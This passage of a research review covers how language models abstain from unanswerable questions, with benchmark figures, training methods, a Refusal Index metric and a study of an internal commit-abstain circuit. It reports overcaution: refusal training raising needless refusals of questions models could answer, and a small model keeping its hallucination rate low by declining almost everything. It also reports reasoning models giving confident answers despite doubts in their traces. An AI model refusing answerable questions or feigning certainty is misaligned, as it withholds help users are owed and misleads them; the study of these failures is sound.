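The models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models abstained hardly any better than the smallest.

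These models are now old. For models of late 2026, *All evaluations*, a set of rankings by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, includes a factual recall index that penalises wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so Gemini 4 Carbon must have led by giving fewer wrong answers. However, this test does not cover defective questions.

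### Reasoning models that notice the problem and answer anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason longer made its answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or worse. Results for o1 were mixed.

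Two models are a small sample, but a separate experiment had similar results. The researchers tested versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly improved abstention, though not on problems with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers but not abstention, reduced it.

The reasoning traces often included doubts before a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

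Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often a model's reasoning mentions that information is missing and how often its final reply abstains. Their remedy for the gap, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to state in writing whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop and abstain if it judges the question unanswerable. The training questions were mainly mathematical, but the test questions also covered history, science and medicine.

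| Method | DeepSeek 14B: noticed | DeepSeek 14B: abstained | Qwen3 30B: noticed | Qwen3 30B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Instruction to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary reward training | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the gap between noticing that information is missing and abstaining. The required format accounts for much of this, since the model is trained to stop once it has written "unanswerable". Noticing the missing information is harder. DeepSeek improved greatly at this, but Qwen did no better than it did with a simple instruction and still overlooked missing information in more than a quarter of cases.

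The training also lowered the share of answerable questions that the models answered correctly, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. The table's averages include test questions from the same source as the training data, so they probably overstate how well the method transfers to new subjects.

### Gains on unfamiliar tests

Liang and colleagues' reward-trained model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions on a test from the same sources as its training data, up from 9.4%. The gains were much smaller on two benchmarks it had never seen, with the rate rising from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. However, the original model already declined most of the unanswerable questions on SelfAware, so there was little room for improvement. Needless refusals rose only from 15.3% to 16.8% on Abstain-QA, but the paper gives no such figure for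 SelfAware.

Prompting alone produced much of the gain from training on the familiar test. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions. It could evidently recognise many of them already but did not abstain by default. Needless refusals were slightly more common with prompting (23.2%) than after training (20.4%).

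In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics, using a reward method designed to keep it from learning to abstain on every question. A sentence in the prompt sets how cautious the model should be. On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

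They then tested the model on AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. Its average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 0.590. The instruction to be careful does carry over to other subjects, then, but these scores do not show how well the model chooses when to follow it. If a share $s$ of the questions in a dataset is unanswerable, a model that always abstains has an F1 score of

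$$F_1=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

which is 0.67 when half are unanswerable. A high F1 score is therefore convincing only alongside the share of answerable questions that the model still answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention without any training, so the cautious wording may account for some of the difference.

### Which questions a model refuses

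A low rate of wrong answers can be equally misleading. In another ranking, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly. A model that knows very little can keep this rate low by declining to answer almost everything.

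Suppose two models each refuse 50 of the same 100 questions, and each would get 50 right if forced to answer them all. The invented figures below show how much can still differ:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have been wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Refused, would have been right | 10 | 25 |
| Answered correctly | 40 | 25 |
| Answered wrongly | 10 | 25 |
| Refusal Index | 0.80 | 0.00 |

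Both models refuse 50% of questions. Model A mostly refuses questions it would get wrong, whereas model B refuses essentially at random.

The last row is a measure from Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* Let $r_i$ be the probability that the model refuses question $i$ and $w_i$ the probability that its answer would be wrong. The Refusal Index is the correlation between the two rankings of the questions:

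$$\text{RI}=\mathrm{Corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(r_i),\,\mathrm{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

The correlation is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors. The printed definition counts refusals as errors, which would inflate the correlation. The actual test avoids this by using answers the model gives when it cannot refuse.

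The test has two passes. The model first answers or refuses each question as usual, and then has to answer the ones it refused. This gives the four counts in the table. Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, that follow a joint normal distribution. The model refuses when the first score exceeds some threshold, and is wrong when the second exceeds another. They find the correlation $\rho$ that best fits the counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

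$$\text{RI}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

For model A, $\rho$ is 0.81 and the index is 0.80. A model with masked knowledge could score below zero, because it refuses the questions it would answer correctly if forced to answer.

Accuracy on answered questions would also separate A from B, at 80% and 50%, but it depends on how cautious the model is. Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five models more or less cautious. The standard deviation of the Refusal Index across prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 39% for the refusal rate. Asking a model to be careful therefore changes how often it refuses far more than it changes which questions it refuses.

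Across 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the index. Claude models had the highest scores, and a model's developer predicted its index better than its size did. But the rankings were less stable than the paper's summary suggests. Agreement among the rankings from eight test settings was 0.47, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones about 0.25.

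The index also doesn't measure how cautious a model is overall. A model that refuses only a handful of questions can score well if those refusals are well chosen and still give hundreds of wrong answers, so a developer needs both the index and the error rate.

### Documents that help and documents that mislead

A model should no longer abstain on a question beyond its own knowledge when a search system supplies a document that contains the answer. Irrelevant documents should not affect whether it abstains, but they often do. In Pan and colleagues' tests of five open models, the average Refusal Index was 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia asked without documents. It fell to 0.32 when half the questions came with documents that lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when half came with documents that contradicted one another.

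Zhou and colleagues compared three methods of refusal training. The irrelevant documents they used resembled the question and so were easy to mistake for useful ones. The first method, R-Tuning, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions without documents. The second added irrelevant documents to every training prompt but still taught the model to answer if it knew the fact itself. The third mixed those examples with prompts that also included a helpful document, and the target for these prompts was always the correct answer.

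In the table, "needless refusals" is the share of questions the model refused among those it could answer without documents. "Overall" is the share of replies that were correct answers or justified refusals.

| Training | Ten irrelevant documents: needless refusals | Ten irrelevant documents: overall | One helpful, nine irrelevant: needless refusals | One helpful, nine irrelevant: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
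| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| Irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |
| Mixed documents | 2.0% | 46.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

When the model was given only irrelevant documents, R-Tuning nearly doubled its needless refusals. The overall score still rose because the model also refused many questions it could not have answered. Training with irrelevant documents gave the best overall result in this setting, but it did the most harm when one document contained the answer, where the untrained model did best.

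Zhou and colleagues found that refusal-trained models tended to decline questions outside their own knowledge even when the prompt contained the answer. The training labels probably explain this, because they record what the model knows without a helpful document. Mixed training avoided needless refusals almost entirely, but the model then refused very little. With ten irrelevant documents, the model declined only 8.6% of the questions it should have refused.

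An alternative method compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, and the difference determines whether the model relies on the documents, ignores them or abstains. Compared with a simple uncertainty cut-off, this raised the overall score of the model trained with irrelevant documents from 67.3% to 72.9% and lowered needless refusals from 46.2% to 17.6%. These figures cover only prompts where every document was irrelevant.

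### The commit-abstain circuit

The gap between noticing a problem and abstaining also appears inside models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. They reduced the choice between answering and abstaining to a single margin, measured just before the reply begins:

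$$\Delta=\max_{t\in\mathcal C}z_t-\max_{t\in\mathcal A}z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$. The set $\mathcal A$ contains tokens that begin an admission such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and $\mathcal C$ contains every other token. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

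To find the components responsible for answering and abstaining, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the network's attention heads and MLP layers. Each gate multiplies its component's output by a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to close all the gates and, separately, pressure to open them. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open promote abstention.

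The two groups together made up about 5% of a typical model's components. Those promoting answering were generally in earlier layers than those promoting abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstention is often too late and too weak to reverse the push towards answering.

They tested this by amplifying each group's output up to threefold. Amplifying the abstention group reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the other group had the opposite effects. Both changes affected the models' general caution more than their ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

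Deleting components gave stronger evidence about that ability. The researchers measured the probability that the margin ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one. Deleting the answering group lowered it by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for deleting the same number of random components. The answering group therefore carries information about the question as well as pushing towards an answer.

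But deleting the answering group also made the models answer more often, contrary to its name. This may be partly due to how the margin is defined. Because $\mathcal C$ contains nearly the whole vocabulary, damage that scrambles the scores will usually leave some token from $\mathcal C$ with the highest score, and the test counts that as answering. The same bias weakens another of the paper's arguments, that even amplifying the abstention group a thousandfold could not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

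A small classifier that the researchers trained on the circuit's activity was 81.4% accurate at judging whether questions were answerable, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin and 69.4% for a similar classifier that used random components. The circuit classifier also beat the margin on two datasets it had not been trained on, for all ten models and two larger ones. This is the best evidence that abstention is more than a habit of wording, because a fixed preference for certain opening words would not separate new answerable questions from unanswerable ones this well.

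Still, the circuit is not known to track whether a model has learned the answer to a question. Every unanswerable question in the study was defective or came with inadequate text, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. The circuit may respond to signs of a defective question and have no role when a model has never learned a fact. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their token list covers only common ways of admitting ignorance.

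The study did not compare models before and after refusal training. The IDK objective acts mainly on the opening tokens that define the margin, so it may act like amplifying the abstention group, reducing wrong answers but increasing needless refusals. Repeating the measurements on a refusal-trained model would show whether the training changes how the circuit responds to the question or only makes the opening words of a refusal more likely.
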